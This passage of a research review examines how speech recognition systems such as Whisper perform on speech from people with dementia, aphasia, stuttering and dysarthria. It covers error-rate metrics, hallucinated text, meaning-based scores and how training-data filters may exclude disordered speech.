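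With one common type of classifier, the human transcripts gave an average detection accuracy of 81.7%. Of the 36 sets of automatic transcripts, seven did better, two did equally well and 27 did worse. The best set reached 84.6% with a word error rate (WER) of 29%. The set with the lowest WER, 26%, reached 79.2%, so fewer errors did not always mean better detection.

Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to recognition errors that exaggerated existing differences between people with and without Alzheimer's disease. For people with the disease, the automatic transcripts contained fewer words, shorter sentences and a higher share of fillers and repetitions than the human transcripts. This explanation is plausible, but the best set's advantage over human transcripts amounts to fewer than two people out of 48, and with 36 sets to choose from, some would probably come out ahead by chance.

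*Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (Samanta, 2026) found that better transcripts improved detection of the disease. With 166 picture descriptions, accuracy averaged over the Alzheimer's and healthy groups was 78.5% with transcripts from Whisper's small version and 73.5% with those from the even smaller base version. Samanta did not test human transcripts, so the result does not contradict the idea that some errors are useful. The classifier did not use very common words such as "the" and relied on specific ones such as "window", "sink" and "overflowing". These were more typical of healthy speakers, so a recogniser that misses them removes evidence that a speaker is healthy.

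In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which words matter for classifying dementia. Their recogniser had a WER of 33.9% on the Cookie Theft descriptions, but only 14.3% on words for things and actions in the picture. Those words made up 9% of the errors in cases where human and automatic transcripts led to the same classification. Most errors in those cases were in common words that had little influence on the classifier. This helps explain why a program can still classify people correctly when a third of the words are wrong.

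### More cases found, more false alarms

Kang and colleagues' classifier was right for 42 of 48 people (88%) with either kind of transcript, but it misclassified different people with each.

| Transcript | Alzheimer's cases missed (of 24) | Healthy people wrongly flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 |
| Automatic | 1 | 5 |

The classifier had been trained on human transcripts, in which healthy people mentioned about twice as many details of the picture as people with Alzheimer's. When the recogniser lost or garbled words, a healthy person's description seemed less detailed, so the classifier was more likely to label it as Alzheimer's. The same errors also led it to correctly identify three more people who had the disease.

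The effect on patients depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have Alzheimer's disease, and the program performs as it did in this experiment. With human transcripts, it would correctly flag about 83 people and wrongly flag 75. With automatic transcripts, it would correctly flag about 96 and wrongly flag 188. The chance that a person with a positive result has the disease would therefore be roughly one in three with automatic transcripts, compared with one in two with human ones. A negative result would be more reassuring with automatic transcripts, because the program would miss about 4 people instead of 17. The experiment was small, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but do not predict results in a real clinic.

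A strong dialect, a poor microphone or dysarthria can also cause recognition errors in people whose memory is intact. A program that treats errors as a sign of Alzheimer's disease may flag these people more often. Its accuracy could also change whenever the supplier updates the recogniser, even if patients speak as before.

### When errors change a test score

Recognition errors are less likely to help in standard memory tests, because each missed answer can lower the score. In *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults*, Gordon and Wais (2025) compared automatic scores from Apple's recogniser on an iPad with human-corrected scores for 223 older people without neurological disease. Errors always lowered the score. When participants named animals for a minute, they averaged 16.7 points from the automatic transcript and 18.4 from the corrected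 one.

Gordon and Wais consider these differences too small to matter in practice because the average difference was below half a standard deviation, the threshold they set for a meaningful one. The one exception was among people over 80 in a task where they recalled words by category, probably because participants forgot to press the record button. But a single missed word could still move an individual patient from just above the cut-off for "below average" to below it.

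Braun and colleagues in Nuremberg tested real patients and found larger problems. They automated the Syndrom-Kurz-Test (SKT), a German dementia test with nine short parts, seven of them spoken. Patients name and recall objects, read numbers, count symbols and read out rows of letters. The program measured either the number of forgotten objects or the time a patient took, up to 60 seconds. The researchers compared its scores for 158 patients with those of the experts who had given the test. The table gives the correlations.

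| Patients | Human transcripts | Whisper transcripts | After changes for individual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impairment (68) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| MCI (44) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Dementia (46) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| All (158) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Agreement was lowest for the patients without impairment. This is partly a statistical effect, because scores that are close together produce lower correlations even when the errors are no larger. The further fall from 0.70 to 0.51 with Whisper suggests that recognition errors also reduced agreement.

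In the letter task, patients read out sequences such as "ABBABA", which are unlike ordinary language. When unimpaired patients read them quickly, Whisper produced hallucinated repetitions. Its word error rate was 105% for this group, compared with 53% for patients with mild cognitive impairment and 63% for those with dementia, who paused more. This reverses the usual pattern, in which recognisers make more errors when the speaker has dementia.

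A rule in the scoring program also favoured the impaired groups. If the transcript contained none of the expected letters or numbers, the program treated the patient as not having answered and entered the worst time, 60 seconds. This was often nearly right for impaired patients, who tended to use the full minute, but a healthy patient who did well could get the worst possible score if Whisper garbled their answers.

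Memory tasks can hide recognition errors when patients are severely impaired, because these patients give fewer correct answers for the recogniser to miss. A patient who remembers two objects gives it two chances for error, compared with ten for a patient who remembers ten. Good agreement with experts on severely impaired patients is therefore weak evidence that a program can judge mild cases, for which screening is most useful.

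For the letters task, Braun and colleagues switched to a recogniser that they could restrict to the expected answers, and agreement for unimpaired patients rose from 0.18 to 0.91. In the counting task, agreement for that group stayed at 0.29. In *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*, a follow-up with the same 158 patients, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) gave a scoring model both the score from the transcript and Whisper's internal representation of the sound. The typical scoring error in the counting task, where Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 123%, fell from 8.1 to 3.7 seconds. These results combine all patients, so they don't show how much scoring improved for the unimpaired group.

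Recognition errors affect simple word counts less. In the PARLO recordings, automatic scores for naming animals correlated at 0.99 with scores from human transcripts, even though Whisper got 17.7% of the words wrong. Most of those errors evidently did not change the relative scores. Results can also look better when researchers exclude people whose speech the system recognises very poorly, though a clinic has to test those people too. Such exclusions partly explain the improved agreement with experts in *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Dementia Screening Tests* (2022), a pilot with 30 patients.

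A patient whose automated test suggests impairment therefore has good reason to ask for a person to listen to the recording before anyone acts on the score. A normal result also calls for caution if symptoms persist, because Kang and colleagues' classifier missed 4 of 24 cases even with human transcripts.

Clinics could find many doubtful transcripts automatically. Woods, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in automated speech transcription during cognitive testing*, ran seven recognisers on recordings of 453 people with an average age of 60. The individual systems' word error rates ranged from 3.7 to 47.7%, while a combination of all seven reached 2.1%. The combination's confidence scores also identified wrong words better than those of the best single system. These participants used headset microphones, and the recognisers were given lists of expected words, so the method still needs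 to be tested on patients with dementia in ordinary clinics.

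## What does word error rate miss?

Word error rate (WER) counts every wrong word the same, so an invented sentence counts as only a few extra words. With disordered speech, WER also depends heavily on what the human transcriber chose to write down. Researchers usually average WER over a whole group of speakers, which can hide people for whom the recogniser barely works.

### What the speaker said and what the speaker meant

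Suppose a person who stutters says "I I want um want the the red cup" and means "I want the red cup". A verbatim transcript records all nine words spoken, while an intended transcript records only the five the speaker meant to say.

| Output | WER against the intended transcript | WER against the verbatim transcript |
|---|---|---|
| I want the red cup | 0% | 44% (4 of 9 words missing) |
| I I want um want the the red cup | 80% (4 words added to 5) | 0% |

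Neither output contains a misheard word. Many studies delete "um" before scoring, which lowers the 44% to 38% and the 80% to 60%, but the repeated words still count as errors. Someone dictating an email would want the first output, while a speech therapist who needs to know where the person stutters would want the second.

*What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 freely available models against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 recordings from FluencyBank, a collection that includes interviews with people who stutter. The table shows the six models with the lowest WER on the intended transcripts, with each model's rank among the 11 in brackets.

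| Model | Design | Intended | Verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | encoder-decoder | 13.9% (1) | 22.0% (2) |
| Whisper large-v3 | encoder-decoder | 16.1% (2) | 25.0% (3) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | transducer | 23.8% (3) | 28.3% (6) |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | CTC | 25.6% (4) | 25.5% (4) |
| NVIDIA CTC | CTC | 27.4% (5) | 17.2% (1) |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | CTC | 30.8% (6) | 28.1% (5) |

The best model for verbatim transcripts ranked fifth for intended ones. Toyin and colleagues attribute this to the models' design, because a decoder's use of context tends to remove repetitions, while a CTC model's output stays closer to the sound. They argue that training data cannot fully explain the difference, since the NVIDIA models were trained on the same recordings.

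That does not seem to hold for Canary. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that Canary was trained on a different collection, Granary, whose transcripts derive from Whisper's output. Canary may therefore have learned to leave out repeated words, as Whisper does. NVIDIA's transducer and its CTC model make a fairer comparison, and they show the expected pattern. The transducer was about four points better on intended transcripts and eleven points worse on verbatim ones. But design only makes this pattern more likely. FastConformer, another CTC model, did equally well on both kinds of transcript, and Whisper beat all but one CTC model on verbatim transcripts.

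Errors also varied with the kind of stutter. Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors with either reference transcript, and repeated word fragments were among the hardest to transcribe. One speaker who meant "I had therapy" repeated "the" and "th" several times while saying it. Canary transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", which matches neither what the speaker said nor what they meant.

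Toyin and colleagues reviewed papers from the main speech conferences of 2020 to 2025 and found only one that scored both kinds of transcript. Many did not specify which kind they had used. Moure and colleagues kept the better of two scores, which is fair to both styles of output, but users can't tell from the resulting average which style to expect.

### Which transcript do people with aphasia prefer?

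Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, showed six members of an aphasia group at Boston University five versions of a sentence that began "H- h- he he wanted to". All six preferred the shortest, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", which leaves out fillers, cut-off words and repetitions. They said it came closest to what the speaker intended. Some thought fuller versions could also be useful in speech therapy as a record of progress.

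Six people from one group cannot represent everyone with aphasia, although their agreement is striking. The version they chose still includes the abandoned start "He wanted to", so it is not quite a transcript of what the speaker intended to say.

Mei and colleagues then measured how much such cleaning changes the error rate. They ran six commercial services in October 2023 on 4,342 recordings of 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 recordings of 216 people without it. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews in which people retell stories and describe pictures. These are the average WERs for the speakers with aphasia:

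| Service | No cleaning | Fillers removed | Fully cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chirp | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 57% | 26% | 23% |
| Amazon | 58% | 25% | 24% |
| AssemblyAI | 61% | 30% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 28% | 26% |
| Rev AI | 78% | 20% | 19% |

Rev AI had the highest error rate without cleaning and the lowest with any amount of cleaning. Most services drop "um" and "uh" by default, so every filler in the reference counts as an error. This cannot be the only reason for the high rates in the first column, because Amazon kept fillers and its rate still fell from 58% to 25%. Differences in spelling or formatting probably contributed.

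In Mei and colleagues' table, Amazon was ahead of Whisper by one point when only fillers were removed, and Whisper was ahead by two points with the fullest cleaning. With differences this small, the choice of cleaning method can decide which service looks better. Mei and colleagues write that Amazon was significantly better with the fullest cleaning, which contradicts their table. They also write that the averages for all cleaning methods lie within two points of each other, but their figures come close to supporting this only when both fillers and cut-off words are removed.

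### What an average hides

With full cleaning, WER was 12 to 17% for people with aphasia and 6 to 9% for the control group, a gap of 6 to 10 points depending on the service. These rates are lower than those in the table because Mei and colleagues pooled all the words here, which gives long recordings more weight, while the table weights every recording equally. Short recordings tend to have higher error rates, and people with aphasia said 27 words per recording on average, compared with 100 for the controls. For someone who mostly gives short answers, the table's higher figure is probably more realistic.

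The error rate also depended strongly on the type of aphasia. The table averages over the six services.

| Type of aphasia | Main difficulty | Speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | finding words, with otherwise fluent speech | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | repeating what someone else has said | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | understanding speech, while speaking fluently | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | producing words and full sentences | 89 | 21.5% |
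| Global | both speaking and understanding | 12 | 30.5% |

The control group's rate was about 7%, so people with anomic aphasia were much closer to the controls than to people with global aphasia. An overall average of 15% would be a poor guide for either aphasia group. Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, though the global aphasia result comes from only 12 people.

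Errors were also more frequent for men than for women, and this gap was wider among people whose aphasia made their speech less fluent. After adjusting for other factors, WER was about five points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers. Only four of the controls were African American, so it is hard to say how race and aphasia combine.

Even these figures leave out some of the worst cases. Mei and colleagues excluded recordings that had fewer than four words or contained a word that ordinary spelling cannot represent. Invented and badly distorted words are typical of some kinds of aphasia, so the error rates for severely affected speakers are probably too low. They also replaced two default models that had performed badly. Microsoft's had a WER of 79% and stopped transcribing during long silences, and Google's had a WER of 57% and often returned nothing. A customer using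 either default would have seen many more errors than the published averages suggest.

Part of the gap between the groups may have causes other than aphasia. When Mei and colleagues compared 1,224 recordings from each group, matched for age, sex, race, education, background noise and number of words, the gap shrank to between one and five points. They call the two analyses consistent, which is true of the gap's direction but hardly of its size. But saying little is itself a symptom of aphasia, so matching on the number of words compares talkative people with aphasia to unusually brief controls, and probably removes some of the effect being measured. The gap of 6 to 10 points in the unmatched recordings reflects how the services performed on people as they actually spoke.

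Pauses explain some of the errors. Silence or background noise made up 30% of the average recording of a speaker with aphasia and 18% of the average control recording. In a statistical model of all the recordings, WER was about 2.3 percentage points higher for every ten points more silence. Cohn and colleagues found the opposite in the Alexa commands, perhaps because the pauses differ in kind. Long pauses in free speech often come from searching for a word.

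### Sentences that nobody said

One speaker in AphasiaBank described how a girl asks her father to fetch a cat named Fluffy from a tree. Whisper transcribed all 20 words correctly, then added "That's my daughter." The three extra words give a WER of 15%, as would three misheard words that any reader could correct. But a reader can't tell from the transcript that the speaker never mentioned a daughter.

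This example comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the first large outside study of such hallucinations. The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text usually differed between runs, so they looked for passages that changed and checked them by hand. After a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", for example, Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in one run and about egg wash in the other.

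Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of the recordings with aphasia and 1.2% of the control recordings. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts to be harmful. Some described violence, some contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and some included phrases typical of websites or video presenters. Such text could be especially damaging in a medical record or an assessment of a job applicant. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed hallucinations that were identical in both runs of Whisper, and the researchers did not count text in other languages.

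Long pauses are a suspected cause of the hallucinations. Silence and background noise took up 41% of the average recording with aphasia and 15% of the average control recording, and a statistical model associated a larger share with more hallucinations. Within the aphasia group, though, the share was only slightly higher in recordings with hallucinations (42.4%) than in those without (40.6%). Pauses may help explain why the groups differ, but they are of little use for predicting which recordings will produce hallucinations.

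In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 affected recordings through Whisper again, and it hallucinated in only 12 of them (6%). In the spring, 312 of 374 transcripts of the same recordings (83%) had contained hallucinations. An update to Whisper in late November is the likely reason for the drop. Chance can explain very little of a drop this large, although recordings chosen for an unusual failure often do better when retested. Nine of the 12 remaining cases were from people with aphasia.

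Mei and colleagues, whose transcripts date from shortly before that update, found 56 hallucinations in Whisper's output and none in the output of the other five services. Of these, 53 came from speakers with aphasia (1.2% of their recordings) and three from controls (0.2%). The gap is much wider than in the earlier study, but the two counts measure different things, because 35 of the 56 hallucinations were in a foreign language, a kind that Koenecke and colleagues had left out. Mei and colleagues may also have missed some, since they checked by hand only the 1,198 recordings with the most suspicious scores.

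Standard error counts would not have revealed Whisper's hallucinations. Among speakers with aphasia, its rate of added words was 5%, the same as for Rev AI, Amazon and Microsoft, and the researchers found no hallucinations in those three systems' transcripts.

### Why a recogniser writes words over silence

Whisper's decoder has no symbol for silence, so it can leave a recording blank only by ending the transcript immediately. Zolkepli explains that when the sound carries little information, the decoder tends to generate likely text instead.

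The training data make this worse. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody had checked by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) points out that silence, noise or music in this audio may be paired with unrelated text. That would explain one of Whisper's most common hallucinations, "Thank you for watching", which often closes online videos.

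Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 for hallucinations on recordings that contain no speech. The model produced words for 62% of 42 recordings of an empty room, 97% of 600 pieces of music and 90% of 1,168 other sounds. It also produced words for nearly all of another 4,421 everyday recordings without a voice, and more than half of these outputs exactly matched a phrase on a list of known hallucinations. WER cannot be calculated for such recordings because the reference has no words, so the formula would divide by zero.

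Other studies report lower rates for the same model. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding of 40.3% for recordings without speech. The rate depends on which sounds are used and on what counts as text. Zolkepli's rate for the empty room rises from 62% to 100% if a lone full stop counts as text. Zolkepli also switched off a step that normally makes Whisper retry when its output looks unreliable.

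None of these figures gives the risk for a person who pauses mid-sentence, because the rest of the recording does contain speech. The error rate also depends heavily on how researchers cut their recordings. Zolkepli found obvious hallucinations and loops in 55% of uncut YouTube clips, but in only 0.4% of podcast and YouTube clips that someone had already trimmed to the speech. A test set with the pauses trimmed away could therefore make a recogniser look much safer than it is for someone with aphasia.

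Loud noise and cut-off speech may trigger more hallucinations than silence does. In February 2024, Mei and colleagues altered 241 of their recordings in seven ways and ran them through Whisper again. Hallucinations increased significantly when they added loud noise throughout a recording or cut it off mid-sentence, but not when they added ten seconds of silence at the start. Whisper often added a word or two of its own to the cut-off sentences. This suggests that unclear or incomplete speech can be as much of a problem as a pause, which would also put people with dysarthria at risk. Across all versions, they counted 85 hallucinations for people with aphasia and 65 for controls, but the groups did not differ significantly for any single change.

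Training a recogniser to return nothing when there is no speech can also make it miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on recordings without speech, produced words for only 17% of the empty-room recordings. But it returned nothing for 58% of test clips in which a sound or word was repeated, and it recognised only 41% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 68% for the model it was based on. For someone who stutters, a recogniser that deletes repeated speech could be worse than one that sometimes invents a phrase.

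Zolkepli got a better balance by also training on spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model produced words for 2% of the empty-room recordings and recognised 83% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for 48% of the everyday recordings that contained no voice, and the results do not show how it would handle disordered speech.

### Do newer models still hallucinate?

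Newer models also hallucinate, although their rates are hard to compare with the older ones. Moure and colleagues counted a hallucination whenever the word error rate exceeded 100% on a recording from the Speech Accessibility Project. By this measure, the rate without written instructions ranged from 2.6% for Voxtral-Small to 27.9% for Audio Flamingo 3, both released in 2025.

The high figure is misleading because Audio Flamingo 3 tended to begin its transcripts with a phrase like "The spoken content of the audio is", which can by itself push WER past 100% on a short recording. A simple instruction that mentioned the speaker's diagnosis brought the rate down to 2.9%. In contrast, the invented daughter in the Fluffy story would not count as a hallucination, because the transcript's WER is only 15%. A WER threshold finds outputs that are mostly wrong, which a reader would often notice anyway.

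Moure and colleagues also read some of the failures and found endless repetitions, paraphrases, fragments of German or Chinese, and passages in which a model discussed how to transcribe the recording. One model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to transcribe about 24% of the recordings. The averages cap WER at 100%, so a refusal counts the same as a long invented story, even though it is far less dangerous for the user because it is obvious.

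All the speakers in this test had a condition that affects speech, so the test cannot show whether newer models still hallucinate more often for them than for other people. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the AphasiaBank studies using current models, with a control group and people to check the output.

A user normally has no reference transcript, so software that flags likely hallucinations would have to work without one. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026), detectors that examined only the text of Whisper large-v3's transcripts became less accurate without a reference. The detector that performed best without one used the decoder's internal values, which are available only to someone who runs the model themselves.

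### Scores that measure meaning

Several newer scores try to measure whether a transcript keeps the meaning. BERTScore uses a language model to turn the words of both texts into vectors and measures how similar they are. SeMaScore is a more recent score for speech recognition. Toyin and colleagues give some examples from stuttered speech, where 1 is a perfect score for both:

| Intended | Output | WER | SeMaScore | BERTScore |
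|---|---|---|---|---|
| twenty percent environmental | 20 percent environmental | 33% | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| to callier center | to calgary center | 33% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| to callier center | to cali or centers | 100% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| you're a bully | your your bullet | 100% | 0.37 | 0.84 |

Unlike WER, BERTScore correctly treats "20" and "twenty" as nearly the same. But BERTScore gives "your your bullet" a score of 0.84. SeMaScore rates that output much lower, yet it scores the wrong place name higher than the harmless "20".

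Negation is another weak point. Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, show that "The project deadline is flexible" gets a BERTScore of 0.87 against a reference that says the deadline is not flexible. They therefore combined three measures:

Score = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × BERTScore + 0.32 × similarity of sound

Entailment is a trained model's estimate of the probability that each sentence logically follows from the other. It should be low when one contradicts the other. Similarity of sound gives credit for a wrong word if a reader could guess the right one by saying it aloud. Six people rated how well 100 transcripts of dysarthric speech kept the meaning. The combined score correlated with their ratings at 0.89, higher than WER or any of the score's three parts alone. The researchers chose the weights to fit these ratings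 and tested the score on held-out examples, but 100 transcripts is a small basis for a general standard.

For many purposes, meaning-based scores lead to the same conclusion as WER. Moure and colleagues used both WER and the score from Phukon and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 100. For Qwen3-ASR, this score fell from 88 for the mildest group of recordings to 75, 49 and 41 as severity increased. The largest drop, from 75 to 49, came at the point where WER also worsened most. At the third severity level, the score ranked six recognisers in the same order as WER. Mei and colleagues calculated nine other scores, some meant to reflect meaning, and all nine were worse for people with aphasia on all six services. These results make it less likely that the gaps come only from harmless differences in wording.

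The choice of score matters more when two recognisers make different kinds of errors. Phukon and colleagues compared a small version of Whisper with a CTC model trained on dysarthric speech. For moderately affected speakers, the CTC model had the lower WER, 30% against 39%, but Whisper had a slightly better BERTScore, 0.63 against 0.61. The CTC model's mistakes tended to sound like the right word, while Whisper's output was closer in meaning by this measure. A family member who knows the speaker might work out the intended words from the CTC model's output. A program that carries out commands might work better with Whisper's output, unless Whisper has produced a plausible command that the speaker never gave.

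Replacing WER with character error rate (CER) is a much simpler change that may capture part of the benefit of meaning-based scores. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026), 119 volunteers compared pairs of transcripts and chose the one that kept the meaning better and was easier to read. When all the raters of a pair agreed, the transcript they chose had the lower WER 75% of the time and the lower CER 86% of the time. The best meaning-based score did slightly better than CER, but the difference could be due to chance. Ties may explain some of WER's poor result, because two transcripts of a short sentence often have the same number of wrong words.

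These sentences came from audiobooks, though, and most of the transcripts were nearly correct. CER may be less reliable when speech is badly distorted. For the hotel sentence from TORGO, the output that was not English had the lower CER, although many readers would find the other output easier to understand.

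## What do training sets contain, and what do they leave out?

General training sets consist mostly of audiobooks, sentences read from a screen and captioned audio from the web. None of the four large sets described below labels speakers who have a speech condition, so nobody knows how much disordered speech they contain. Indirect evidence suggests that they contain very little, and that common ways of cleaning the data may remove the most severely affected speakers.

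### Four general training sets

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks recorded by almost 2,500 volunteers for the LibriVox project, according to OpenSLR, which distributes the set. People who volunteer to read whole books aloud probably speak fluently and do not tire quickly. The developers cut the recordings into short pieces and matched them to the text of the books. They put about half of the training material into a group called "other". According to a copy of the set's documentation on Hugging Face, this group contains speech that did not count as clean "for some (possibly wrong) reason". The label would not distinguish a strong accent from a bad microphone or a hoarse voice.

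Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, also uses read speech, but anyone can contribute. Volunteers read out sentences shown on a website or in an app, many of them from Wikipedia (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, *Common Voice*, 2019). Other volunteers then listen and vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. Two votes in favour admit it to the official training and test sets, and two votes against mark it as invalid. In 2019 the collection had 2,508 hours in 38 languages, of which 2,019 hours had passed. Speakers can state their age, gender and accent, but the form has no field for a speech condition, so a researcher could not identify contributors with dysarthria, though there may well be some.

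Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web that already had transcripts. About 438,000 hours are English speech with English transcripts, 117,000 are in other languages, and 125,000 pair foreign speech with an English translation. The speakers are whoever appears in these recordings, and Radford and colleagues do not describe them further in their account of the data. They removed transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those entirely in capitals or without commas. They also trained a first model, ranked the audio sources by the model's error rate on them and by their size, and inspected the worst by hand, finding many with incomplete or badly timed transcripts.

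OpenAI never released that data, and Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) built a public counterpart in *OLMoASR*. They started with 3 million hours of English web audio and kept about 1 million. When they trained their smallest model on data checked only for language, it got 37.2% of words wrong on average across 14 test sets. Removing transcripts with repeated lines lowered this to 22.7%. A different filter, which compares human transcripts with machine ones, lowered it to 20.7% on its own but removed more than half of the audio.

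### How much disordered speech have researchers recorded?

Separate collections of disordered speech exist, but most are small. The UASpeech and TORGO figures below come from *Towards Personalized Federated Learning for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zhong, Geng and colleagues, 2026). The Speech Accessibility Project (SAP) figures come from Nguyen and colleagues and cover the part of the collection they used for training.

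| Collection | Size | Speakers | Type of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech | about 103 hours | 16 with dysarthria, 13 without | single words |
| TORGO | 13.5 hours | 8 with dysarthria, 7 without | single words and sentences |
| Project Euphonia (Google) | 1 million recordings by 2021 | hundreds at least | mainly read phrases |
| SAP | about 950 hours | over 1,100, with five conditions | commands, read sentences, answers to questions |
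| DementiaBank | no single total | varies by study | picture descriptions, interviews |
| AphasiaBank | no single total | 321 with aphasia and 216 without in Mei and colleagues' selection | interviews, stories, picture descriptions |

Many research groups contribute to the DementiaBank and AphasiaBank archives, and each study uses its own selection of recordings. Because the groups recorded people mainly to study their language, the speech is more natural than a list of commands but harder to use for training a voice assistant.

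The totals can overstate how much disordered speech there is. When Zhong and colleagues removed UASpeech's 13 typical speakers and the silence, the 103 hours shrank to 26.8. The remaining recordings repeat the same 155 common and 300 uncommon words. Many SAP speakers also read the same prompts, though the repetition is less severe. Among 47,929 recordings of speakers who were not in Nguyen and colleagues' training data, 78% used a sentence that was in that data, though these recordings included extra copies of repeated prompts.

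Severe dysarthria is scarcer still. Of the 11,218 SAP recordings that Moure and colleagues tested, only 152 (1.4%) had an average severity rating of 4 or more out of 7. At that rate, the 950 hours would contain about 13 hours of such speech. This estimate is rough because it is based on the number of recordings, not their length, and slow speakers take longer over each one. The mix of conditions in SAP has also changed as the project has grown.

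Even SAP is tiny compared with general training sets. Its 950 hours equal 0.14% of the 680,000 hours used to train the first Whisper. The ratio is smaller for newer models. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, which made the fewest errors in Moure and colleagues' test, was trained on 40 million hours. SAP's 950 hours would be 0.0024% of that.

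These percentages compare sizes and do not measure how much disordered speech the general sets contain. Alsayegh and Masood report that 170 people in 100,000 have dysarthria. As a rough estimate, if people with dysarthria spoke in captioned web audio as often as everyone else, Whisper's data would include about 1,160 hours of dysarthric speech. That is more than the SAP data, but only one hour in 590 of Whisper's, and most of it would probably be mild. The real amount is likely to be lower, because people who are hard to understand have fewer opportunities to give lectures or present videos.

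Zhong and colleagues point out that more recordings are hard to collect because many speakers have limited mobility and health-related data raises privacy concerns. Outside English, some speakers cannot use the newest models. *CANDOR* includes 194 people with dysarthria who speak languages that Qwen3-ASR does not cover, including Slovak and Akan.

### Do filters remove disordered speech?

The filter that helped Ngo and colleagues most is also the one most likely to remove severely dysarthric speech. It removes a recording if the WER between its human transcript and a machine transcript exceeds 50%, or a single segment if the WER exceeds 70%, on the assumption that the human transcript is faulty. But the WER can also be high when the human transcript is right and the machine transcript is wrong.

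Alsayegh and Masood's results suggest who would be affected. All eight commercial services averaged a WER above 50% on severe dysarthria, so a video with one such speaker would usually fail the test for whole recordings, even with a perfect human transcript. If a typical speaker interviewed someone with severe dysarthria, the whole recording might pass, but the segment filter could then remove many of the dysarthric speaker's answers. At least 28% of the severe utterances in the benchmark would have exceeded the 70% limit. Speakers with mild or moderate dysarthria averaged a WER below 32% on every service and would usually pass, as would most people with dementia.

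This is an inference from two sets of published figures. Ngo and colleagues did not count how much disordered speech their filter removed. But they published the identifiers of the recordings before and after filtering, so another group could search the rejected recordings for disordered speech and count it.

Language filters carry a similar risk, because software can mistake dysarthric English for another language, as GPT-4o did when it produced something like Welsh. Ngo and colleagues dropped any recording that their detector did not identify as English. For Whisper, Radford and colleagues kept recordings identified as another language if the transcript was in English, and used them as examples of translation. Whisper's training data could therefore include dysarthric English labelled as Welsh.

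Other projects use simpler rules. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* rejected 17.8% of its clips of broadcast speech, as *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports:

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected clips |
|---|---|
| more than half silent | 45.8% |
| speech too quiet relative to the noise | 26.7% |
| shorter than two seconds | 17.6% |
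| fewer than three words | 5.6% |
| other reasons | 4.2% |

These rules are sensible for broadcasts, but they could remove a lot of valid speech from people with aphasia, who often pause for long stretches and give short answers. The noise rule could also remove speech in a soft voice, which is common in Parkinson's disease. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes another rule that drops clips with an implausible number of words per minute, which could exclude very slow speakers. No published study has measured any of these effects on disordered speech.

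Developers have good reasons to filter, though. The Greek-English team trained an early model on data that included about 40,000 clips whose transcripts did not match the audio, and the model learned to invent fluent continuations. After the team added the speed rule and a timing check, these hallucinations disappeared from its tests. Such errors seem to affect people with aphasia more than other speakers, so keeping all the doubtful clips could harm them too.

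A better approach is to find out why a clip is difficult before removing it. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) separates difficult but valid speech from clips with a missing recording or a wrong transcript, and requires a speaker of the language to decide unclear cases. It warns that deleting the clips current models transcribe poorly would bias the data towards an artificially easy form of the language. The warning concerns accents and dialects, but the reasoning applies equally to dysarthria. Human review is impractical for very large datasets, however. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) works with 72 million Japanese clips and uses a recogniser's character error rate to judge how accurate the labels are.

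In Common Voice, people decide which recordings to accept, and they may be more forgiving than software. The listener sees the sentence while the recording plays, which makes unclear speech easier to follow. Some listeners will still reject a slurred or repeated word, and no one can tell from the published vote counts how often that happens to people with a speech condition.

### When the transcript leaves words out

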